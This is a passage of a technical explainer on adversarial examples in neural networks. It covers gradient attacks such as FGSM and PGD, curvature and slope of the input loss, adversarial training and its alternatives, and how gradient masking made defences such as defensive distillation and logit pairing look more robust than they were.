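| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.72 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 | −1.0 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.4 | −0.60 | −1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.8 | −1.20 | −2.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | −1.50 | | |

After the first step, the slope along v has changed sign, so PGD lowers v from then on. At the third step, u would reach 1.2, but the projection brings it back to 1. The answer flips at the same step.

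If the score were exactly linear, PGD's extra steps would gain nothing, because every step would have the same signs and PGD would end at the same point as FGSM. But in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' tests on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, a single step left over a third of the images correctly classified, while 20 steps left almost none. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) counts PGD's advantage as evidence against the linear explanation, since it suggests that local nonlinearity matters. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), which studies how PGD behaves in robustness tests, still cites the linear explanation among the accounts of why networks are vulnerable.

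### Neither the worst change nor a cause

PGD finds the most damaging change in the example above only because of where it starts. From u = −0.5 and v = 0.8, it would move to u = −1 and v = 1 and stay there. The score at that corner is −0.5, and any small move within the budget raises it, so following the slope cannot lead PGD to the corner where the score is −1.5. Running PGD from several random starting points makes it less likely to miss the lowest score. A 2018 survey, also titled *Adversarial examples*, describes a similar remedy for one-step attacks, which is to take a random step first in case sharp curvature at the original input hides the steepest direction.

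When a network has thousands of inputs, the box of allowed perturbations has too many corners to check them all. An attack that fails may have missed an adversarial example, so accuracy under projected gradient descent (PGD) is only an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy.

A successful step also does not show why the boundary was so close. Montanari and Wu discuss a geometric explanation. If inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions and each class covers a fixed share of it, almost every input lies near the boundary, whatever the boundary's shape. This explains why adversarial examples exist but, as they point out, not why a single gradient step finds them. Another explanation is that images contain patterns that help predict the label but that an invisible change can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy will use them. This explanation is compatible with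 near-linearity, because a network could respond linearly to such a pattern.

A third idea is that networks behave well on realistic images but badly on inputs just outside that set, where they had no training examples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* argues that adversarial examples also exist among realistic images, so this can't be the full explanation. It proposes that the set of inputs a network treats as belonging to a concept has far too many dimensions. A gradient step could succeed under any of these accounts, so we can't use its success to decide which is right.

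### Text has no small steps

Everything above assumes that an input can change slightly, as when a pixel gets a little brighter. But a language model reads tokens, and each token is an entry in a fixed list, so it can only be swapped for another entry. The entries are numbered, but a limit on how far those numbers can change would be meaningless, since tokens 500 and 501 may be unrelated.

A language model still has a gradient to follow, because its first layer replaces each token with a vector and backpropagation can compute the slope of the loss along every coordinate of that vector. But a short step from one token's vector normally ends at a point that corresponds to no token, so no text could produce it. Changing a token in the text means moving to another token's vector, which is some distance away.

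The first-order formula is unreliable over such distances. Suppose that the loss along the straight line from one token's vector to another's is

0.2 + 0.5t − 0.6t²

where t = 0 is the first token and t = 1 is the second. A tenth of the way along, the slope at the start predicts a loss of 0.25, and the true loss is 0.244. At the second token it predicts 0.7, and the true loss is 0.1. The gradient has the right sign for a short step that text doesn't allow and the wrong sign for the replacement that it does. With an image we could shrink ε until the prediction was good enough. Here the distance between the two vectors is fixed.

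The argument from many small changes is also weaker for text. FGSM works on images partly because it can change thousands of pixels slightly, while a small change to a text replaces a few tokens completely. Deciding which changes are small enough to keep the correct answer the same is also harder, because replacing one word with "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The gradient is at best a rough guide to which replacements might raise the loss, and confirming that one does requires computing the loss on the changed text.

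## What does the loss look like around an input, and how does adversarial training change it?

Images, unlike text, allow small steps, so we can plot the loss around a photograph much as we plot it around a set of weights. This time the network stays fixed and the image moves. We choose two directions, a and b, with one entry per pixel value, and compute

ℓ(x + αa + βb, y; θ)

at each point (α, β) of a grid. Input plots are far cheaper than plots over the weights. A grid of 51 by 51 points takes 2,601 image evaluations, compared with 130 million when every point needs the whole CIFAR-10 training set. They also avoid the problem with rescaled layers, because the rescaling doesn't change the outputs. But each plot covers only one image, and the surface around the next image may look quite different.

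### Choosing the axes

Most input plots use one axis chosen to raise the loss, such as the gradient or the direction of an attack, and one random axis. In *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019) showed how much this choice matters by plotting the same CIFAR-10 classifier with different axes. They plotted the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, rather than the loss. This difference is zero at the decision boundary and negative where the network is wrong.

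The boundary was far from the image when the second axis was random, but close to it when the axis was set to the signs of a gradient. This held for all three ways of computing the gradient. Some of the misclassified regions began less than one grey level from the image.

We can estimate the size of this effect using the linear score from the last section, which had 3,072 weights of size 0.1. With a budget of 8 grey levels, a step along the signs of the gradient changes the score by 9.6, while a step of the same size along random signs typically changes it by 0.17. A plot with two random axes is therefore nearly flat. If the score starts at 2, a plot with the gradient as one axis shows the answer flipping about a fifth of the way to the edge.

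Yu and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones. The ordinary networks had sharp peaks and steep slopes around the image. Around a digit, the adversarially trained network had a high plateau that ended at a distance of about 0.3, the same as its training budget. Under attack, this network was 96.8% accurate, while the ordinary network was 1.3% accurate.

### Before and after adversarial fine-tuning

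Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used a similar plot, with one axis perpendicular to the decision boundary and the other in a random direction. They took an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on adversarial examples for 20 passes. Starting from a trained network made it easier to attribute any change in the landscape to those examples. Afterward, the boundary was straighter and further from the image. The loss surface, which had curved strongly in some directions, looked much more like a tilted plane.

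A plane can't show whether the loss changed in the same way along the other 3,070 dimensions, so they computed the curvature profile and averaged it over 100 test images. The profile is all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian, sorted by size.

Computing the exact Hessian would have missed most of the bending, because a ReLU network's output bends only at the edges between its linear pieces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead compared the gradients at two points a distance h apart:

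Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h

where z is a direction of length 1. Take a function that is 0 for negative u and equal to u for positive u. At u = −0.1 its second derivative is zero. With h = 0.5, the second point is at u = 0.4, the slope has risen from 0 to 1, and the estimated curvature is 2. An attacker who moves by 0.5 will meet that bend, so the estimate over a distance is more useful than the exact value.

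In the ordinary network, a few eigenvalues were large and most were small. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the large ones. It also changed which attacks worked, as the robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 shows:

| Attack | Ordinary network | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

(DeepFool repeatedly treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it.)

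On the ordinary network's curved loss surface, where the gradient changes along the way, 20 steps lowered accuracy by 37.8 percentage points more than one step did. If the network had been tested with FGSM alone, more than a third of its answers would have seemed safe. On the straighter surface of the fine-tuned network, which is harder to fool, the difference was only 4.1 points.

### How curvature shortens the distance to a wrong answer

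Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derived a bound on the length of the smallest change that fools a two-class network. Let c be the loss margin, which is how far the loss has to rise before the answer flips. Let g be the gradient and ν the largest curvature, and suppose that the second-order formula from the first section is accurate. A change of length r can then raise the loss by at most

‖g‖r + ½νr²

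because the most damaging change imaginable would follow both the steepest slope and the strongest curvature. Setting this equal to c and solving for r gives the lower bound:

r ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With a slope of 1 and a loss margin of 1, the bound approaches 1 as the curvature ν approaches zero, because the loss then rises in nearly a straight line. The bound falls to (√9 − 1)/4 = 0.5 at a curvature of 4 and to (√25 − 1)/12 ≈ 0.33 at a curvature of 12.

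Moving along the most curved direction is one way to reach the boundary, so it also gives an upper bound on the distance. This bound has the same form as the lower one, with ‖g‖ replaced by the part of the gradient along that direction. If this part is 0.5, the upper bounds for the same three curvatures are 2, 0.59 and 0.37. The two bounds are close together when the curvature is high, and they are equal if the gradient points exactly along the most curved direction.

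In the small classifier from the first section, the loss equals log 2 at the decision boundary, so we can compare the bound with the true distance. At the input (1, 1), the slope is 0.377, the curvature is 1.05, and the loss has to rise by 0.566 to reach log 2. The second-order formula gives a lower bound of 0.74, but the true distance to the boundary is 0.63. The formula overestimates the distance because it ignores the increase in curvature on the way to the boundary. The bound is a good guide to how curvature affects robustness, but it can't certify that an input is safe.

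### Does low curvature cause robustness?

Adversarial training might make a network robust in some other way and lower the curvature as a side effect. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks without adversarial examples and penalised the curvature directly. They added this term to the loss:

γ · ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising all 3,072 directions would have taken too long, so they chose z by taking the signs of the gradient and scaling the result to length 1. As the last section explained, the gradient tends to point towards high curvature. They fine-tuned ordinary networks with this penalty for 20 passes over CIFAR-10, then attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255:

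| Network and test | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no attack | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, no attack | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

The penalty gave the ResNet most of the robustness that adversarial training gives, with only two backward passes per training step, compared with around ten for strong adversarial training. Adding attack steps barely lowered the WideResNet's robust accuracy, which was still 41.1% after 100 steps. An attack that doesn't use backpropagation was less effective than PGD, leaving robust accuracy at 44.5%, so the penalty probably hadn't just made the gradients useless to an attacker.

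This is fairly strong evidence that adversarial training works partly by straightening the loss surface. The evidence doesn't completely isolate the effect of curvature, because smaller gradients everywhere would also lower the penalty and, according to the bound, a gentler slope helps too. The remaining gap of 7.4 points for the ResNet may come from bends that a second-order formula doesn't capture or, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest, from a poor choice of γ and h.

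### Too linear or too steep?

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed fragility on networks being too linear, yet the curvature penalty makes networks more robust by making them more linear. The conflict disappears once we separate slope from curvature. A linear loss has no curvature, but it can be as steep as we like. The lower bound shows how the two combine for a loss margin of 1:

| Curvature | Slope 0.5 | Slope 1 | Slope 2 |
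|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.27 |

The slope gets steeper from left to right, and the curvature increases from top to bottom while the slope stays the same. Both changes always bring the wrong answer closer. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument is about the slope. Thousands of small slopes add up to a steep climb, and because the climb is fairly straight, an attack can exploit it in one step. Bending the surface without making it less steep would defeat some one-step attacks but leave the network open to attacks with more steps.

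The bottom row also shows that reducing the slope increases the distance much less when the surface is strongly curved. With no curvature, reducing the slope from 2 to 0.5 makes the distance four times as long. At a curvature of 12, the same reduction lengthens it by only about a third.

Adversarial training lowers the slope as well as the curvature. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the sum of the absolute slopes at each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The average was 3,892 for an ordinary Swin-B, a type of transformer for images, and 37 for an adversarially trained one. In the adversarially trained network, the average was 11 at images that withstood a ten-step attack and 76 at images that didn't.

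### Penalising the slope

If a gentle slope helps, we could leave out the attack and penalise the slope at the unaltered training images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues added a penalty proportional to

ε · (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)

which is the first-order estimate of how much an FGSM step would raise the loss. Researchers had tried such penalties before, with disappointing results on large datasets. This time the penalty came close to adversarial training on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients:

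| Training of Swin-B | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Slope penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

Training with the penalty took about 60% as much computation. The gap to adversarial training grows with the budget, as we would expect if the penalty controls the slope at the image but not what happens further away. (The adversarial training used ε = 4/255 throughout, so training for a smaller budget might have widened the gap at 1/255 and 2/255.)

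The success depended on the activation function. Swin-B uses GELU, which is smooth, whereas the slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Training with a slope penalty requires differentiating the gradient, which these jumps make harder. When Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ReLU version of ResNet-50 with the penalty, its ordinary accuracy fell sharply and its robust accuracy barely rose. With GELU in place of ReLU, the same network reached 30.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 31.60% of an adversarially trained ReLU version. Switching to smooth activations improved robust accuracy under adversarial training by only about one point.

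These results are good evidence that much of the benefit of adversarial training comes from its effect on the slope of the loss around an input. They don't show that every network with small gradients is robust, because the gradient at a single point doesn't measure how the loss curves nearby.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

A third type of penalty measures how badly the first-order formula fails near the image:

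|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − g · δ|

For the attacker's step in the small classifier, the slope predicted a rise of 0.142 and the true rise was 0.242, so the departure from linearity was 0.100. *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization* (Li and Spratling, 2022) describes a method called LLR that searches near each training image for the change δ where this departure is largest. It then penalises both the departure and the size of the gradient. The penalty covers bending and steepness, but the search and the extra differentiation slow training.

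A related method, gradient alignment, penalises the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. It is meant to prevent catastrophic overfitting, a sudden failure that can occur when adversarial training uses one-step FGSM instead of many-step PGD to save time. Within a few passes over the data, accuracy under one-step attacks rises towards 100% while accuracy under many-step attacks falls to zero.

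Plots of the loss around an input show what goes wrong in catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) plots the loss around images from three datasets, with one FGSM step as the unit of distance. After catastrophic overfitting, the loss has a bump close to the image and flattens out further along the FGSM direction. A training example one step away lies beyond the bump, so it can have a low loss even though a shorter step would increase the loss more. The same shape appears in all three datasets, whereas the distortions after ordinary training follow no consistent pattern.

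Straightening the loss surface prevents this failure more reliably than it outperforms PGD training. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) compared several methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet. Under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, ten-step PGD training reached 48.33% accuracy, gradient alignment reached 45.75%, and ELLE-A, a faster linearity penalty, reached 43.52%. Training took 2.34 hours with PGD, 3.02 hours with gradient alignment, and 0.97 hours with ELLE-A.

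### Curvature can return during training

Fine-tuning for 20 passes made the loss surface less curved, but longer adversarial training can undo some of this. After a certain point, robust accuracy often keeps rising on the training images while it falls on the test images, which is called robust overfitting. Li and Spratling tracked the slope and curvature of the loss around inputs during training and found that the curvature grows as training continues.

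Their explanation starts from the second-order formula. Adversarial training lowers the sum of the ordinary loss and the increase caused by the attack. That increase depends on slopes and curvatures, so training on strong adversarial examples keeps both small. But on a curved surface, a change to the input that raises the loss through one slope may lower it through another slope or a curvature, which makes the most damaging change harder to find with the attack used in training. The attack's examples become weaker compared with those of a 50-step attack, and training on them limits the slopes less. The slopes then grow, and robust accuracy on test images falls.

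Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tried to keep the curvature down by changing the activation function. In a two-layer network, the Hessian of the score over the inputs is proportional to the activation function's second derivative, so a function that bends less should give a less curved surface. Measurements on adversarially trained ResNets agreed: the largest input curvature was higher with more strongly curved activation functions. The robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

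| Activation function | Training images, end of training | Test images, end of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT (most curved) | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| GELU | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| Mish | 57.00% | 49.18% | 49.62% |
| SiLU (least curved) | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

The gap between training and test images shrank from 45 points to 7, mostly because the networks did worse on the training images. The best robust accuracy barely changed, and a ReLU network did slightly better than all four, at 51.06%. These results are consistent with the bound, which predicts a benefit only if the slope and the loss margin stay the same. Networks that fit their training images less well may have smaller margins. But the results do mean that we can't rank adversarially trained networks by curvature alone.

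### Flatter plots as evidence in 2025 and 2026

Papers that propose a new defence often include a pair of input plots, one for an older method and one for the new method, and present the flatter surface as a sign of greater robustness. You and Lee do this for a training loss that adds two terms to the ordinary loss:

ℓ(x) + Δf · ∇ℓ_f + ¼‖Δf‖²

where Δf is the change in the network's scores under attack and ∇ℓ_f is the gradient of the loss over those scores. The sum is an upper limit on the loss under that attack. They applied it to FGSM-CKPT, a one-step training method that varies the size of the step, and plotted the loss around one image on a grid of 50 by 50 points. One axis was the gradient and the other was random. The surface was much flatter with the new loss.

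Because one image gives a limited view, they also averaged the largest input curvature over 1,000 test images, and it was generally smaller with the new loss. Under AutoAttack, the new loss raised the accuracy of FGSM-CKPT from 37.22% to 41.53%. But the same loss, though designed to flatten the surface, made FGSM-RS less robust. FGSM-RS starts its single step from a random point, and its accuracy fell from 43.34% to 38.48%. They attribute this to FGSM-RS often producing poor adversarial examples, so that the new loss smooths the surface in the wrong places.

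In *AdaGAT*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) train a small network to guide a larger one while both are learning. They plot the loss along the direction found by a 20-step PGD attack and a direction of random signs, and describe the surface as visibly flatter. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack rose from 52.23% to 53.87%, or 164 more correctly classified images in a test set of 10,000. For such a small improvement, accuracy under AutoAttack is much better evidence than the shape of the loss surface.

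The weakest version of this plot uses two random directions. *DRIFT* (2025) presents a defence that passes images through random filters, and plots the loss within 3/255 of an image along two random directions of length 1. The surface is smooth and almost flat, with the loss changing by only about 0.00005 overall. The paper takes this as a sign that the defence doesn't rely on making gradients uninformative, but the surface around a very fragile network could look just as smooth at this scale. The 3/255 is the total length of the change. Spread over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, it changes a typical pixel value by about a twentieth of a grey level, and by even less in a larger image.

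Some papers combine plots with measurements over many images. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) plots the loss along the attack direction and a direction perpendicular to it. It also measures the average length of the input gradient over the data and how much the gradient's length and direction vary when a little noise is added to the input.

### The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

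RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack. In July 2026, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reported that its most robust CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 was a WideResNet-94-16 with a modification called MeanSparse. It classifies 93.6% of test images correctly without an attack and 75.28% under AutoAttack. (*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) gives first place to another network with the same architecture.)

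This is a large improvement on the 43.7% and 45.8% that adversarial training achieved in Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' comparison, although those figures come from a weaker attack. It is also far above the 53.44% average for the 98 CIFAR-10 networks, none more recent than 2024, that Bunzel examined at this budget. The leading robust network misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary classifier. For another 18.3% of images, AutoAttack finds a change of at most 8 grey levels per pixel value that makes the robust network misclassify them.

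## When does a flat-looking input landscape conceal fragility?

Adversarially trained networks have gentler input landscapes than ordinary ones, but a landscape can also become gentler while the network stays just as easy to fool. Multiplying both weights of the two-input classifier by 10, to (30, −10), has this effect. The score at the input (1, 1) rises from 2 to 20. Every other score also grows tenfold and keeps its sign, so the classifier gives every input the same answer as before.

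A sign step of size ε now changes the score to 20 − 40ε, so the answer still flips at ε = 0.5. The loss around the input looks completely different:

| At the input (1, 1) | Weights (3, −1) | Weights (30, −10) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.127 | 2.1 · 10⁻⁹ |
| Slope | 0.377 | 6.5 · 10⁻⁸ |
| Curvature | 1.05 | 2.1 · 10⁻⁶ |
| Loss after a sign step of 0.3 | 0.371 | 0.0003 |
| Loss after a sign step of 0.6 | 0.913 | 4.018 |
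| Sign step that flips the answer | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The logistic loss hardly changes while the classifier gives the right answer a probability close to 1. Making the weights ten times larger reduces the rate at which the loss falls per unit of score from 0.119 to about 2 · 10⁻⁹, so the loss becomes far less sensitive to the input despite the larger weights. A plot covering input changes of up to 0.3 would show a clear slope for the original weights but look flat for the larger ones.

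The lower bound from the last section, which combines slope and curvature, is far too large here. It puts the decision boundary at least 820 away, when the true distance is still 0.63, because it assumes the curvature at the input stays the same all the way to the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues warn that small gradients can give a false sense of robustness for this reason.

In exact arithmetic, FGSM would still work, since it uses only the signs of the slopes. But in 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the right answer rounds to exactly 1. If the software computes the slope from the difference between that probability and 1, the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. This is gradient masking: damaging input changes exist, but the gradients no longer point to them. The attacker can undo it by dividing the score by 10 before computing the loss, or by following the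 gradient of the score instead.

### Defensive distillation

A defence called defensive distillation had much the same effect on real networks. It trains a network with its logits (the class scores that the last step turns into probabilities) divided by a constant T, called the temperature. It then trains a second network of the same size on the first one's probabilities, again dividing by T. Both networks learn larger logits to make up for the division, so the second becomes extremely confident when the division is dropped after training.

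Defensive distillation looked very effective on handwritten digits, where the success rate of one attack fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. After they divided the logits by T again and made two other small changes to the attack, it produced the chosen wrong answer for 96.4% of images. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, so distillation had added no protection.

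*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) confirmed that the gradients of distilled networks mostly round to zero, and its own attacks succeeded on every image tested. Rounding doesn't fully explain why other attacks failed, because FGSM still failed when the logits were divided by the distillation temperature T to prevent it. The paper could not explain why.

### Nine defences from one conference

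Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. The defences' designers claimed that all nine could withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but did not prove it. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's name for masking that follows from how a defence works. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partially.

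The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) keeps the paper's division into three types. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence is random. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. The table gives accuracy under attack as first claimed and as Athalye and colleagues measured it:

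| Defence | Gradients | Claimed | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing | 46% | 9% |

(Random resizing was tested on ImageNet and the rest on CIFAR-10, all with a budget of about 8/255.)

Rounding the inputs shows what shattering does. If the two-input classifier, with its original weights, first rounds each input to the nearest 0.2, its loss is constant between the points where the rounded value changes, so the gradient there is zero. But a sign step of 0.55 still moves (1, 1) to (0.45, 1.55), which rounds to (0.4, 1.6), where the score is −0.4. An attacker can find this step by running the network with the rounding and ignoring it only when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is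 slightly wrong but good enough to follow.

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its inventors wanted to break the linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, but the encoding mostly stopped the attack used to test it from working properly. Combined with adversarial training, it kept 30% accuracy under attack, less than the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone.

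The attack on the random-resizing defence averaged the gradient over many random resizings at each step. The defence's inventors had dismissed a stronger attack of this sort as "computationally impossible".

These nine papers, all from one year, are too small a sample to estimate what share of all defences rely on masking. But each had passed peer review with a claim of robustness to strong attacks. The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training.

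Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- An attack that doesn't use gradients succeeds more often than one that does.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random changes find adversarial examples where gradient steps find none.
- A much larger budget doesn't make the attack much more successful.

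A defence can mask gradients without showing any of these signs, so passing all five checks doesn't prove that it is robust.

### Logit pairing and bumpy ground

The rescaled classifier's loss looks flat around an input even though a small change to that input can still change its prediction. A bumpy loss surface can also conceal fragility, because a gradient-based attack can get stuck at a low local maximum and miss the changes that would fool the classifier.

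*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed a penalty on the difference between a network's logits for an image and for an adversarial version of it. The paper reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 16/255, compared with 1.5% for standard adversarial training. The attacks in this test targeted a randomly chosen wrong class.

In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the network released with the paper that proposed this defence. The original evaluation code used 20 attack steps by default. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%. The defence's inventors replied that their published figures came from other networks, which they hadn't released, so the test doesn't strictly refute those figures.

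Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images, with the signs of the gradient as one axis and random signs as the other. Around some images, the defended network's loss surface was lower and bumpier than an ordinary network's. This helps explain why a 20-step attack wasn't enough, but only the longer attack showed that the network was fragile.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also tested two versions that need less computation. Clean logit pairing compares the logits of unaltered images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table gives accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The SPSA attack estimates slopes from the loss at random nearby points, without backpropagation.

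| Training | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 large steps | The same, 10,000 starts | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% | 54.1% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.9% |

The number of starting points matters because, on a bumpy loss surface, only a few of them may lead to an adversarial example. If one start in a thousand does, a single run has a 99.9% chance of missing it, but the chance that 10,000 independent runs all miss is less than 1 in 20,000.

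Adversarial logit pairing remained robust on MNIST, but the accuracy under attack of the version its inventors had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the method's small advantage over adversarial training on MNIST was real or another effect of a distorted loss surface.

Plotting the loss along two random directions usually hides fragility, yet such plots still showed many small peaks for some defended networks. A rough surface along random directions is therefore a serious sign of fragility, although a smooth one is little evidence of robustness.

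### Randomness that roughens the surface

Averaging over a defence's randomness gives the attacker the true gradient at one point, but on rough ground the true gradient can also mislead. Suppose the loss at a distance u from the image is

0.5u + 0.02 sin(100u)

The ripples change the loss by at most 0.02, but the slope is 0.5 + 2 cos(100u), which has the wrong sign at about 42% of points. If the attacker averages the slope over nearby points sampled with a standard deviation of 0.03, the ripple in the slope shrinks from 2 to about 0.02, and the underlying slope of 0.5 becomes easy to follow.

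Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues added this averaging to PGD in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022). They tested four defences that add random noise inside the network, one of them their own, and a fifth, Anti-Adversaries, that isn't random. Around a CIFAR-10 image, all five had rough loss surfaces, while an undefended ResNet-18 had a smooth one. But an ordinary ResNet-18 fails completely under attack at the budget plotted here (8/255), as the last section showed, so its smooth surface did not indicate robustness.

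Adding smoothing to a 100-step PGD attack lowered the accuracy of Eustratiadis and colleagues' own defence from 58.6% to 37.6%, and that of Anti-Adversaries from 43.6% to 25.9%. Smoothing works best when the attack also averages over the network's randomness. A ten-step attack on one of the noisy defences left 50.6% accuracy with neither technique, about 49% with either one alone, and 34.8% with both. Some of the additional drop may come from more computation, since the combined attack averages 256 gradients per step rather than 16.

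These results show that roughness accounted for part of the defences' apparent robustness. The remaining accuracy could reflect real robustness, or a better attack might remove it too.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Gradient masking can also arise during training without anyone designing it, as in catastrophic overfitting, where accuracy collapses under PGD but not under FGSM. *SORA* traces how this happens:

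1. Early in training, the loss rises almost in a straight line along the FGSM step. The end of the step is therefore close to the worst point within the budget, and accuracy is about the same under FGSM and PGD.
2. The training examples all lie a full step from their images, so the network can lower its training loss by lowering the loss there. The decision boundary starts to wrap around the image and its FGSM example, and the loss between them begins to bulge.
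3. The bulge grows until the network misclassifies inputs inside it. PGD finds them with its shorter steps, while FGSM passes over them.
4. Some FGSM examples now have a lower loss than the original images, and training on them tends to distort the surface further.

A simple curve reproduces the bump from the last section, though not the flat stretch beyond it. Let the loss of a two-class network along the FGSM direction be 0.1 + 4t − 4t², where t = 1 is the full step. The loss is 0.1 at both ends and 1.1 in the middle. The network misclassifies the image wherever the loss exceeds log 2 (about 0.693), which is between about 18% and 82% of the full step. FGSM takes the full step and lands beyond this region, so the image seems safe.

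The paper's measurements on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. The first two columns are for a network trained with FGSM, and the last two for one trained with ten-step PGD:

| Test budget | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
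| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 31.47% | 16.96% |

The FGSM-trained network seems far more robust at 5/255 than at 3/255. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. Testing with FGSM at several budgets would therefore have exposed the problem even without PGD.

The collapse often happens within a single pass over the data, but the gradients change shortly beforehand. In one run, the angle between the gradients at the start and end of the step began to widen about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Training already computes both gradients, so checking the angle adds almost no computation.

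Most remedies stop the network from learning to expect examples at one fixed distance. FGSM-RS does this with its random starting point, and N-FGSM adds more noise and doesn't pull the result back inside the budget. Other methods penalise bends in the surface, as gradient alignment does. SORA adjusts the length of the step. In the curve above, the slope is 4 at the start and −4 at the end of the full step, so it reaches zero at

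1/(1 − (−4)/4) = 0.5

of the step, which is the top of the bump. SORA estimates this ratio of slopes from earlier batches, uses it to set a maximum length, and draws a random length up to that maximum for each pixel value.

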